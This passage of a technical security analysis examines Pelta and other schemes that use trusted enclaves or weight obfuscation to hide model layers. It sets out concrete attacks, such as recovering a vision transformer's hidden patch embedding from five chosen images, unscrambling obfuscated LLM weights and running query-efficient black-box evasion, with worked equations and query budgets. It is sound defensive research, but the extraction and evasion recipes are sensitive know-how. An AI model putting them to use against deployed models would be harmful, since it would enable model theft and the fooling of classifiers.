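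Encryption and the nonlinear layers still made TEESlice slower than an unprotected model. On a desktop with an SGX enclave and a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, it classified 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 103 to 495 for unprotected models and 2 to 8 for models run entirely in the enclave. Moving data between the enclave and the graphics card took 36% of the time, and computation on the graphics card took 3%.

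*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, extends the method to large language models by using LoRA matrices as the private part. Li and colleagues again report the same protection as shielding the whole model, with about a tenth of the computation that other partitions need.

Against evasion attacks, TEESlice has different strengths from Pelta. It encrypts the values that leave the enclave, so an attacker can't get the exact gradient at the enclave boundary and use a substitute layer to extend it back to the input. But the backbone is public, including its first layer, so an attacker can compute the backbone's exact input gradients. Images that fool the backbone alone may also fool the full model, since the two share most of their layers. TEESlice also protects only inference, so using it in federated learning would require keeping the slices secret while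 every client trained them.

### Pelta's three replies

Queyrut and colleagues knew about BPDA and gave reasons why it should be difficult to use against their shield.

Their first reason is that the server soon replaces the model. This limits an attacker's time only during training, and only weakly, because the first layer changes little between late rounds and a substitute trained in one round is a good starting point for the next. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because making an attack take longer does not make a defence more robust. An enclave could enforce a quota on forward passes, but clients need thousands of passes for ordinary training, and an attacker can recover the patch embedding with a handful of images.

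Queyrut and colleagues' second argument is that training a substitute becomes harder as the shield grows, until it takes as many resources as the federation has. This is reasonable for a shield that covers most of the network, but Pelta's shield covers about 0.3% of ViT-L/16, and the client's device already trains the full model in every round. They also cite work by Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner as evidence that substitutes are limited. That work concerns defences that transform images at random, whereas the front end of a vision transformer performs the same linear calculation every time.

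The third reply is that the defender can train its own first layers instead of taking them from a public checkpoint. This would remove the easiest attack. But if the transformer blocks keep their public weights, a new patch embedding has to produce vectors that those blocks can use, so training tends to push it back towards the public one. To get a very different embedding, the defender would have to retrain the blocks as well and lose much of the benefit of starting from a checkpoint. Even then, an attacker who trains on the enclave's outputs would be unaffected, because that attack doesn't rely on public weights.

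### Secret keys instead of hardware

A defender can also hide the patch embedding without an enclave by shuffling the pixels in each patch according to a secret key. If K is the matrix that performs the shuffle, the model computes

(xK)E = x(KE)

so shuffling the pixels has the same effect as using the secret matrix KE on the original patch. For patches with 768 values there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible orders, far too many to try.

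The key has to stay secret from the attacker, but in federated learning every client needs it to run the model. If K or KE is in ordinary memory, a dishonest client can read it and compute the exact gradient. Secret keys therefore make more sense for a model that runs on the operator's server. On a client's device, an enclave would have to hold the key, and the defence would become a version of Pelta with a different first layer.

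Such a key could help against the attacker who has the public checkpoint, but only if the defender trains the network on shuffled patches, so that KE differs from the public matrix. This takes extra training and may reduce clean accuracy. If the defender just shuffles the pixels and rearranges the rows of E to match, the model computes the same function as before, and the public embedding still gives the right gradient.

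Athalye and colleagues allow that this kind of secrecy can have some value. They broke image quilting, a defence that rebuilds each picture from patches of clean images, but note that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. In the attack on ShadowNet, however, a public model was enough to undo most of the secret reordering. A keyed patch embedding is also still linear, so an attacker who can observe its outputs can train a substitute for KE in the same way as for E, without finding the key.

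## What the enclave's output reveals about the hidden layers

An attacker without public weights or training data can still study the hidden layers by comparing the images that enter the enclave with the values that come out. Pelta's algorithm stores every shielded output in the enclave, but Queyrut and colleagues note in their discussion of overhead that the last one has to leave so the clear layers can run.

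Queyrut and colleagues mention that a device may need to encrypt data crossing the enclave's boundary. Encryption doesn't hide the data from the device's owner, because the ordinary processor must decrypt it before computing with it. The client therefore sees the boundary activation for every image, and it also chooses the images.

### Recovering the patch embedding from five images

In a vision transformer, the enclave's output for patch i is

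zᵢ = xᵢE + a + pᵢ

where xᵢ is the patch, E the patch embedding matrix, a the constant added after the multiplication and pᵢ the position vector for that place. The attacker submits two images, x and x′, and subtracts one output from the other:

zᵢ − zᵢ′ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)E

The constant and the position vector cancel, leaving only the matrix and a difference between patches that the attacker chose itself.

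Each patch has 768 values, so the attacker needs 768 linearly independent differences, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If it stacks the patch differences as the rows of a matrix X and the output differences as the rows of Z, then Z = XE, and therefore

E = X⁻¹Z

Every patch goes through the same E, so a pair of 224-pixel images gives 196 differences. One reference image and four others give 4 × 196 = 784, which is enough. The attacker therefore needs five images, only one more than it would need without the position embedding.

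The attacker can even avoid inverting a matrix. It makes the reference image black and sets one value to the maximum in each patch of the other four images, choosing a different value each time until it has covered all 768. If the maximum is 1, each output difference is then one row of E.

An attacker who knows E can multiply the boundary gradient δᵢ by Eᵀ to get the input gradient, exact up to rounding. The attacker can also subtract xᵢE from any enclave output to get a + pᵢ. This doesn't separate the constant a from the position vector pᵢ, but the model uses only their sum. The attacker can therefore rebuild the whole front end in ordinary memory and stop calling the enclave, which makes the model as easy to fool as it was without the shield.

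This is derived from the equation Queyrut and colleagues give for the front end, not from an experiment. They expected the shield to prevent quick reconstruction, whether by comparing inputs with outputs or by repeated queries, but the attacker in their tests tried neither. Both Pelta papers also concede that, for the first operation in many vision models, the boundary gradient is "merely a linear transformation of the correct gradient", a transformation that can be found with five images.

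With d values per patch and N patches per image, the attacker needs d/N images, rounded up, plus the reference. Larger images contain more patches, so the attacker needs fewer of them. At 384 × 384 pixels, three images are enough, including the reference. ViT-B/32 has only 49 patches with 3,072 values each, so the attacker needs 64.

The client can repeat the recovery after every broadcast. It may not need artificial images, because it could estimate E by least squares from the 98,000 patches in 500 ordinary photographs. This estimate would be less accurate for fine textures.

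### Shields with nonlinear steps

Queyrut and colleagues rely on two learned operations, or one that can't be inverted, to keep the hidden values uncertain. But two linear operations in a row are equivalent to one, because (xA)B = x(AB). An attacker who compares inputs with outputs learns the product AB. A and B remain uncertain, but the attacker doesn't need them, because the input gradient depends only on the product.

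A non-invertible operation prevents anyone from recovering the input from the output. This protects a secret image, as in Gu and colleagues' system, which hides a user's pictures from a cloud provider. Pelta's attacker, however, supplied the image and wants the weights.

ReLU is an example. The shield on the ResNets contains a convolution, batch normalisation and a ReLU. At inference, batch normalisation multiplies each filter's output by a fixed number and adds another, so it merges with the convolution into one linear step. For a window of pixels x, the shield's output is

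z = max(0, w·x + c)

with 27 weights in w and one constant c for each filter. When the output is zero, the attacker learns only that w·x + c was not positive. A positive output gives it an exact linear equation. The attacker needs 28 such equations per filter, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 windows, so one image of random noise would usually provide several hundred. The same output also shows the ReLU's slope.

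The BiT models standardise their filter weights before applying them to the image, so the convolution remains linear in the pixels. If the shield ends with padding, the attacker can recover the filters by passing two images through the shield. The first is all black, and the second is black except for single bright values at least seven pixels apart, so that no 7 × 7 window contains two. BiT's first convolution moves two pixels at a time, so each bright value meets only about a quarter of each filter's positions. Four placements for each of the three colours, or twelve bright values in all, cover the whole filter.

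Recovering the filters takes more work when the shield includes max-pooling, as it does for BiT in the first Pelta paper. Each output is the largest of nine neighbouring results, and the attacker cannot see which one. But the attacker can take any image and change one pixel value slightly. Unless another result was nearly as large, the same one remains the largest, so the output changes by the pixel shift times a single filter weight. Each pooled output depends on a square of 11 × 11 pixels, so the attacker can change many pixels at once if they are 11 apart. Covering all 121 positions in the square for each of the three colours takes 363 altered images, which together with the original reveal all the filters.

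| Shield | Images needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 or ViT-B/16, 224-pixel images | 5 |
| ViT-B/32, 224-pixel images | 64 |
| ResNet-56 or ResNet-164, ending with ReLU | usually 1 |
| BiT-M-R101x3, ending with padding | 2 |
| BiT-M-R101x3, ending with max-pooling | at most 364 |

The numbers in the table follow from the structure of the layers and assume the enclave returns its output in ordinary floating-point precision. The convolutional networks need the fewest images, except where the shield ends with max-pooling. They also did worse when the attacker merely guessed the hidden layers.

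### Deeper shields

Recovery becomes much harder when the enclave holds several layers with nonlinear steps between them. However, a stack of linear layers and ReLUs is still piecewise linear. If the attacker moves the image along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, which produces a kink where the rate changes abruptly. By comparing the slopes on either side of the kink in different directions, the attacker can find the weights that feed the unit, up to scale. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these kinks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to extract ReLU networks layer by layer. Their attacker saw only the network's final output, while a Pelta client sees every value at the boundary.

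Transformer blocks in their usual form have no such kinks, because their nonlinear functions are smooth. They also stop an attacker from changing many patches at once and measuring each patch's effect separately. Up to the position embedding, a change in one patch affects only that patch's row of the output, but after the first self-attention layer, every row depends on every patch. To measure the shield's Jacobian directly, an attacker would then have to change one pixel value at a time, which takes 150,528 enclave runs for one gradient at 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker could get the gradient from the changes in the loss alone over those same runs, so reading the boundary activation would not help with this particular attack.

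A shield that includes the first attention block resists exact recovery considerably better than the one Queyrut and colleagues tested. However, one block of ViT-L/16 is already too large for some TrustZone devices. The attacker could also skip exact recovery and train a substitute on the enclave's outputs.

### Surrogates trained on intercepted features

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), by researchers in Pisa and Cagliari, measures how useful a network's intermediate values are for evasion attacks. In the setup studied, a small device runs the first layers and a cloud server runs the rest. The attacker doesn't know the architecture or weights on either side, but intercepts the values that pass between them, called features. In one scenario, the first layers run in an enclave, and a side channel leaks either the features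 or the key that encrypts them. In another, the attacker is an ordinary customer of the service who is entitled to see the features.

The attacker first has to work out the shape of the data, because the device sends each set of features as one long list of numbers. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have similar values, so the covariances between entries in the list form a pattern that repeats with the width of the original grid. The researchers recovered the correct width in every case they tested, using 512 lists per model.

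Next, the attacker trains a surrogate, a complete substitute network whose gradients it can compute. The training loss adds two terms:

α · ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² + β · (difference between the final outputs)

f(x) stands for the intercepted features and g(x) for the surrogate's values at a chosen layer. Extra layers make their sizes match. When the attacker can't see the victim's final output, it uses the image's true label instead.

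The victims were MobileNetV2, ResNet56 and VGG16, three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was a VGG16 trained from scratch on 5,000 test images, and the researchers kept the other 5,000 for evaluation. In the main experiments, they split both the victim and the surrogate after the second block. The table gives success rates for GFCS, an attack that uses the surrogate to find directions in which to change an image and checks them against the victim. Each attack was limited to 100 queries and a change of length 1.0.

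| Victim | Surrogate trained on class scores only | Trained on class scores and features | Trained on true labels and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet56 | 69.6% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.4% | 89.2% | 88.2% |

An attacker who saw the features but none of the victim's answers did better than one who saw all its class scores but no features. The features also made the attacks less visible. In another attack, with 25 queries and no limit on the change, they reduced the average length of the change to images for ResNet56 from 0.80 to 0.43. In a pure transfer attack, which runs PGD entirely on the surrogate with a pixel limit of 8/255, the researchers report that features raised the success rate from 61% to 96%.

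The samples seem to have been small. All the rates in the table are consistent with 92 or 93 attacked images per victim model, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The gains for ResNet56 and VGG16 are well above that margin, but the gain for MobileNetV2 is less certain. None of the victim models was a transformer.

Pelta's attacker knows the architecture and the split point and has the victim's real clear layers, so it has to imitate only the shielded part. If features help an attacker who must guess everything else, they should help this one at least as much.

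### Partitions that disguise the weights outside

Other designers try to keep the whole model secret while still using a fast graphics processor. They place the large weight matrices outside the enclave in scrambled form, where the graphics processor multiplies by them, and the enclave corrects the result. Most of these systems protect language models from theft, but an attacker who unscrambled the weights could also compute exact input gradients.

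The simplest disguises reorder the columns of a matrix and multiply each by a secret number. Neither step changes a column's direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, exploited this with an attack called ArrowMatch. Fine-tuning usually turns a column only slightly, so the attacker can find each scrambled column's original position by comparing its direction with those of the columns in the public checkpoint. The attacker then estimates the columns' lengths from examples labelled by the victim. On four language models with five kinds of disguise, Wang and colleagues report recovering the private weights with over 98% accuracy.

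They also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions before reordering the columns. Each column wᵢ becomes

w̄ᵢ = sᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where sᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret vector that all the columns share. This stopped ArrowMatch. A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke it by exploiting the shared vector. Their attack finds the direction of v from the whole set of scrambled columns using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the dominant directions in a matrix. It then removes that direction from every column. If v pointed along the last coordinate, for example, the attacker would simply ignore the last coordinate and still have all the others to match against the public model.

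The attack needs the public checkpoint and the scrambled weights, but no queries or training data. On six combinations of model and task, it put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in their original places. The rebuilt classifiers, including a ViT-B/16, gave the same answer as the victim model on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair ArrowCloak by using many shared vectors instead of one. On BERT-base, a language model, the rebuilt copy gave the same answer as the victim model on 95.53% of inputs when the disguise used 64 vectors and on 48.05% when it used 512. The task has two possible answers, so 48.05% is about what guessing would give. But the attacker still put 99.98% of the columns back in order, and the repair requires a lot of computation. With r shared vectors, correcting the output of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 2r/768 times as much work as the original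 multiplication. At r = 512, the enclave does a third more work than it would by doing the multiplication itself.

Wang and colleagues supported ArrowCloak with a mathematical argument linking it to Learning with Errors, the problem of finding a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. Many encryption schemes depend on this problem being hard. Liu and colleagues point out that such an argument must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation in a similar form, which does not establish that the equation is hard to solve.

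Some systems, such as TEESlice, disguise the values passing through the network. The enclave adds a random mask m and later subtracts its effect, mW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Computing mW for a fresh mask takes as much computation as the multiplication the enclave is meant to avoid, so designers prepare a small set of K masks with their results and combine them in random proportions. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) show in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that an attacker can exploit this shortcut. Every combined mask lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, so the data are unmasked in directions perpendicular to it. By collecting values over many queries, an attacker can identify the subspace and then the secret order of the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and their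 attack does not need a public version of the model.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest analysis so far. It describes the weight disguises of several published systems as combinations of four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask built from a few shared vectors. In every combination, most of each column's direction remains visible. The paper's attack, Collapse, lines up several scrambled versions of the same matrix, removes the shared vectors, locates the altered entries, and fine-tunes the result on a small set of labelled examples. The defence itself supplies these versions, because many systems regularly change their secret keys to stop attackers from accumulating information.

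Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix columns with each other and also disturb the rows. On average, these reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to that of a black-box attack. They tested the new disguise only against the unmodified Collapse attack and do not claim general security. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack its designers anticipated, so an attack designed for the new disguise would be a more informative test.

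### Remedies for Pelta and their costs

Scrambling the boundary activation would not protect Pelta. Suppose the enclave multiplies each row of its output by a secret invertible matrix T, and the first clear layer reverses this. The attacker's five images now reveal ET instead of E, and its boundary gradient becomes δᵢ(T⁻¹)ᵀ. Combining the two gives

δᵢ(T⁻¹)ᵀ · (ET)ᵀ = δᵢ(T⁻¹)ᵀTᵀEᵀ = δᵢEᵀ

which is the true gradient. The attacker doesn't need to know that the scrambling took place.

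Adding random noise to the output, or rounding it heavily, makes the estimate of E less accurate. If the noise is s times as large as the part of the output that depends on the image, and the attacker submits M images of random pixels, least squares gives a relative error of about

r = s · √(768 / (196(M − 1) − 768))

With 1% noise, nine images bring the error to 1%. With noise as large as the signal, which would probably ruin the model's accuracy, 400 images bring the error to 10%. Even with a 10% error, the attacker keeps more than 99% of the gain from each step.

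The enclave could instead refuse images the attacker has made up, for example by accepting only pictures signed by the device's camera. This would require trusted camera hardware and exclude training data from any other source. The attacker could also still learn E from ordinary photographs, though more slowly.

A mask used only once, as in the TEESlice system, avoids the flaw that Saini and colleagues found and hides the values completely. But the mask can be removed correctly only after linear operations, so the enclave would have to take the data back from the graphics processor for every nonlinear step. In ViT-L/16 this means four exchanges in each of 24 blocks, or 96 per image, where Pelta needs one. The enclave would also need the product mW for every mask. For a single image, these products take up about 174 MB in single precision, and computing them takes as much multiplication as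 running the same layers in the enclave. The device could compute them while idle and store them encrypted in ordinary memory, but the method would still not cover training.

Running the whole network in the enclave would keep every intermediate value secret without any masks, but Li and colleagues put the slowdown at up to fiftyfold. ArrowCloak, an obfuscation method that Liu and colleagues later broke, reduced the total overhead of this full shielding by a factor of only 2.83 on an SGX machine.

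## Attacks that need no gradient from the shielded model

An attacker can also ignore the shielded layers and work only from the model's answers. Queyrut and colleagues concede in their second paper that Pelta has "no defense capabilities against black-box attacks". The same limit applies to any partition, because even an enclave that held the whole network would have to return an answer for each image for the device to use the model. At best, a partition turns a white-box attacker into a black-box one, so it cannot raise a model's robust accuracy above what the model achieves under black-box attack.

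### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker sees the probability the model gives each class, changes the image slightly and measures how the scores change. In the earlier two-value example, the model's score was 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂. The image (1, 0.5) scores 0.25, (1.01, 0.5) scores 0.265 and (1, 0.51) scores 0.225. Dividing each change from the first score by 0.01 gives 1.5 and −2.5, the exact input gradient. This takes three queries and no knowledge of the hidden matrix.

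A real image has too many values to test one at a time, so the attacker tests random directions that change all of them at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, estimate the gradient as

ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ [ (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ ] · uᵢ

Here F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, u₁ to uₘ are random directions with normally distributed entries, and σ is a small step. Each direction takes two queries. For an image with d values, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + d)). On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, 100 queries give a cosine similarity of 0.13. A sign step along that estimate raises F by roughly 13% of the largest possible increase, and the attacker can take many steps.

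With this method, Ilyas and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier give a label of their choice in 99.6% of cases, using 4,910 queries on average. On ImageNet they succeeded in 99.2% of cases with 24,780 queries.

Newer attacks need far fewer queries, partly because any wrong label counts as success. SimBA adds or subtracts one random pattern at a time. Square Attack places coloured squares on the image at random and keeps those that move the scores towards a wrong label. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, which trains a tiny network on past queries to predict how well a change would work. RIBA then adjusts its proposed changes to raise that prediction before querying the victim model again.

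| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: success | Queries, mean / median | ViT-B/16, ImageNet: success | Queries, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 / 116 | 80.4% | 1,154 / 690 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 / 67 | 99.9% | 204 / 102 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 / 50 | 100% | 311 / 79 |

The pixel limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Krone and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and counted queries only for successful attacks.

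In Pelta's tests, a shielded ViT-B/16 still classified 87.1% of its ImageNet images correctly under APGD, which had a looser pixel limit (0.062) than RIBA. RIBA fooled a ViT-B/16 on all 1,000 images tested. The two groups may have used different ViT-B/16 weights, but the shield would not have changed RIBA's result because it leaves every output the same. The attackers in Pelta's tests would have done better to run a black-box attack than to use the boundary gradient and their random layer.

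Adversarial training stops most of these attacks. Against an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, RIBA succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with exact gradients and 10,000 steps. In this small sample, hiding the robust model's gradient would not have lowered the attacker's success rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that two other black-box attacks also worked less well on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one.

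### Following the boundary with labels alone

A decision-based attacker sees only the model's top label. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker measures distances instead of slopes. For a direction v, define

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + r·v

The attacker first finds a direction from the input that leads to a wrong label, then locates the decision boundary along it by repeatedly halving the search interval. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting length. The attacker then alters the direction slightly, measures the distance to the boundary again and keeps the new direction if the boundary is closer. The attack succeeds when this distance falls within the allowed limit.

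The older HopSkipJump attack uses many queries to estimate which way the decision boundary faces. RayS considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It flips the sign for large blocks of the image and then for smaller ones, keeping each flip that shortens the distance to the boundary. ADBA uses fewer queries by comparing two candidate directions with each other instead of precisely measuring the distance to the boundary along each.

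*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves on the starting point. DPAttack builds its first pattern from the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, without using any queries, and then flips whole regions of that pattern. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each method fooled a ResNet-50 at a pixel limit of 0.05.

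| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Transformers are vulnerable to label-only attacks too. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on CLIP's ViT-H-14, a very large vision transformer, DPAttack's success rate with 50 queries was 32 percentage points above ADBA's. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) measured how much the SurFree attack had to change ImageNet images to fool ViT-B/32. The median ℓ2 norm of the change fell from 9.3 with a budget of 1,000 queries to 2.5 with a budget of 15,000, in a setting where some queries used twice as much of the budget as others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with norm 2.5 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image shifts each value by less than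 2/255.

Making the model output a specific wrong label is harder, but research on these targeted attacks is also moving towards small query budgets. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents a method that outperforms HopSkipJump and several newer attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Queries on the attacker's own device

Attackers of online services have to limit their queries because the operator can charge for them or block the account. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore describe access to scores or labels partly by the number of queries the attacker has left. Ilyas and colleagues contrast rate-limited services with a self-driving car, whose owner can take it apart, feed in their own signals and query the network as often as they like.

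In federated learning, the server exchanges weights with the client but never sees the images that the client classifies, so it cannot count or refuse the client's queries.

The time an attack takes is the number of queries multiplied by the time per query. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured 3.5 milliseconds per image for VGG-19, a convolutional network, on a data-centre GPU. The last column assumes a much slower device that needs 100 milliseconds per image.

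| Number of queries | At 3.5 ms each | At 100 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 311 (RIBA's mean for ViT-B/16) | 1.1 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 3,000 (DPAttack's budget for 100% success) | 10.5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 35 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 58 minutes | 28 hours |

These times exclude the attacker's own calculations between queries, which can run on another computer. Queyrut and colleagues put enclave calls at a few milliseconds at most. At 1 millisecond each, the calls would add 10 seconds to 10,000 queries. An attack on one image could therefore fit into even a very short training round.

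### Surrogates with a different architecture

A transfer attack needs no queries to the victim's model, but its success depends on the angle between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's. That angle tends to be wide between a transformer and a convolutional network because they respond to different patterns of pixels. A convolutional network combines distant regions of the image only in its later layers, while a vision transformer compares distant patches from its first block. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found slight evidence of this difference in the largest 2% of gradient entries, where runs of neighbouring values with the same sign averaged about 1 in length in convolutional networks and 2 in vision transformers.

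In Pelta's ensemble experiments, an attack that in effect followed only the gradient of BiT, the convolutional model, fooled BiT on nearly every CIFAR-10 image but fooled the transformer on fewer than 1%. Attacks seemed to transfer more easily in the other direction, from the transformer to BiT.

This mismatch protects a federated model only if the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture. Pelta's attacker knows it and can choose a surrogate of the same type, or build a better one from a public checkpoint or the enclave's output. An attacker who doesn't know it can use several different surrogates at once, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the effect of a mismatch.

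An attacker can also combine surrogates with queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates to guide a label-only search. Even a poor surrogate can save many queries. By the cosine formula above, an attacker who tests random directions on a 224-pixel image needs about 3,000 queries for an estimate with a cosine of 0.1. A surrogate whose gradient has that cosine gives an equally good starting direction without any queries.

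### Returning labels only

The defender could respond by withholding the scores. Under Pelta's partition, the last layers run in ordinary memory, where the client can read their output, so the defender would have to move the last layer into an enclave as well. For ViT-L/16 with the thousand ImageNet classes, that layer has about a million weights, or 4 MB, and each image would need a second enclave call. Applications would also lose the confidence scores they use to identify doubtful predictions. The operator could withhold scores only after training ends, because until then an enclave around the last layer has to return a gradient.

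Hiding scores also no longer slows attackers down much. In 2017, reducing the output to the ten highest scores raised the mean number of queries in Ilyas and colleagues' ImageNet attack from 24,780 to 104,342. By 2026, DPAttack needed an average of only 180 queries to fool ResNet-50 using labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists 401 queries for Square Attack, which uses all the scores, on the same type of network and with the same pixel limit. The figures come from separate experiments, but they give little reason to expect hiding scores to protect a model much.

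### Limiting queries inside the enclave

An enclave can count the images it processes and stop at a limit, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest, but they treat a million queries as feasible for an attacker. A useful limit would have to be far lower, and honest clients also need many forward passes. A client that trains on 500 images five times each per round makes 2,500 passes. At RIBA's mean query count for ViT-B/16, that is enough to attack eight images, and an attacker interested in one road sign needs to attack only one. After training, a camera that classifies ten frames a second makes 864,000 queries a day.

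The enclave would also have to count images instead of calls, because RIBA can submit many candidates in one call. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues cut the average number of calls from 107 to 13 by sending 64 images at a time. Clients who work together could pool their allowances, since they all query the same model.

A more selective rule would restrict only repeated queries about similar images. Blacklight, a defence for online services, looks for such queries, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that it detected none of the queries made by DPAttack. A stricter detector would often block legitimate use, because successive frames from a camera also look alike. Even a limit of 20 queries per image would not stop every attack, since DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 39.5% of images within 20 queries.

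With Pelta's shield, a client could also avoid the limit by recovering the hidden layers from the enclave's output and running the whole model in ordinary memory.

### Giving each client a different copy

The remaining option is to let the attacker fool its own copy of the model but prevent the same adversarial examples from working on other copies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues study a seller who gives each buyer a different version of one classifier. Buyers see only the labels from their own copy, whose weights sit in an enclave or on a server. The researchers compare three ways of making the copies differ.

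Independent training starts each copy from a different random seed. A second method keeps the trained model M and mixes its class probabilities in a secret order πᵢ for each buyer i:

Mᵢ(x) = (M(x) + α · πᵢ(M(x))) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.8, the value used for CIFAR-10, a confident "cat" prediction becomes 0.56 for cat and 0.44 for the class secretly paired with it, which may be "truck" in one copy and "frog" in another. The predicted label stays the same, but an attacker has to overcome a different pair of scores in each copy. The third method adds the output of a secret watermark detector to the scores. An attack then mostly changes how the image matches the watermarks, which differ in every copy.

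The table shows how often an image that fooled one copy of VGG-19 also fooled another. Every figure would be 100% if the copies were identical. GeoDA is another label-only attack, and the road signs come from a German dataset.

| How the copies differ | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | GeoDA, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump, road signs | GeoDA, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
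| Mixed class scores | 34.0% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Secret watermarks | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

These rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is. Both attacks search for the smallest change that works, so their images end up just across the decision boundary, where a slight difference between copies can make them fail. An attacker who used the whole pixel limit to push images further past the boundary would probably fool more copies. Attack success also rose gradually when Zhang, Xu and colleagues let several buyers combine their copies.

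Training an independent copy for each client would take a lot of compute in a federation. Each copy took 3,800 seconds to train on a data-centre GPU, so 100 clients would need about 106 hours. No single party holds all the data, so every copy would need its own federated training run. Clients would then help train copies meant for others, and could attack those copies directly unless an enclave hid them. Personalised methods such as pFedDef avoid separate runs, but produce models that are more closely related than independently trained ones.

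Changing the scores after training adds much less overhead. The watermark method adds 2 KB of storage per copy and 0.4 milliseconds per image, and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5%. Mixing the scores adds almost no runtime overhead and lowered accuracy to 94.0%. However, mixing works only if the model returns labels without scores, because anyone who sees the scores can identify each class's partner from one clean image per class and undo the mixing.

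Queyrut and colleagues suggest adding Pelta to this scheme so that a small enclave would be enough. But Pelta's unshielded layers would let the client see and attack the original probabilities M(x) before mixing. With α = 0.8, an image fools every mixed copy, whatever the secret order, if the original model gives a wrong label more than 83% probability. Mixed copies therefore need an enclave large enough to hide the original model's output as well as its first layers.

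## Running time, larger enclaves and hardware security

A larger enclave hides more of the model but slows the device down. Layers inside the enclave usually run on an ordinary processor core instead of a graphics processor, and moving data in and out takes time. Queyrut and colleagues estimated how much memory Pelta needs but did not measure its running time, because they only simulated the enclave. In both papers, they leave measuring speed on real devices to future work.

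### One image and one training step

Classifying an image with Pelta takes one call to the enclave. The ordinary processor passes in the image, and the enclave runs the shielded layers and returns the boundary activation. The clear layers then run outside the enclave. For ViT-L/16 in single precision, the image takes up 0.6 MB and the boundary activation 0.8 MB.

A training step calls the enclave twice. The forward call works as it does in inference, except that the enclave keeps the values it needs to update its own weights. The ordinary processor then runs the clear layers, computes the loss and back-propagates to the boundary. The backward call sends the boundary gradient, another 0.8 MB per image, to the enclave, which uses it to update the shielded weights and returns only a message that it has finished. Large blocks of data therefore cross the boundary twice per inference and three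 times per training step.

The calls themselves take at most a few milliseconds each. A client that trains on 500 images five times each, one image at a time, makes 5,000 calls per round. At 1 millisecond per call, the calls add 5 seconds to the round.

The computation inside the enclave probably costs more. The time for one image is roughly

T = c · s + n₁/v₁ + n₂/v₂

where c is the number of calls and s the time per call. The shielded layers need n₁ multiplications, which the enclave performs at speed v₁, and the clear layers need n₂, at speed v₂. The patch embedding of ViT-L/16 takes 196 × 768 × 1,024 ≈ 154 million multiplications, and the rest of the network about 400 times as many. If the graphics processor outside is 100 times as fast as the enclave, the shielded layers take a quarter as long as the clear ones.

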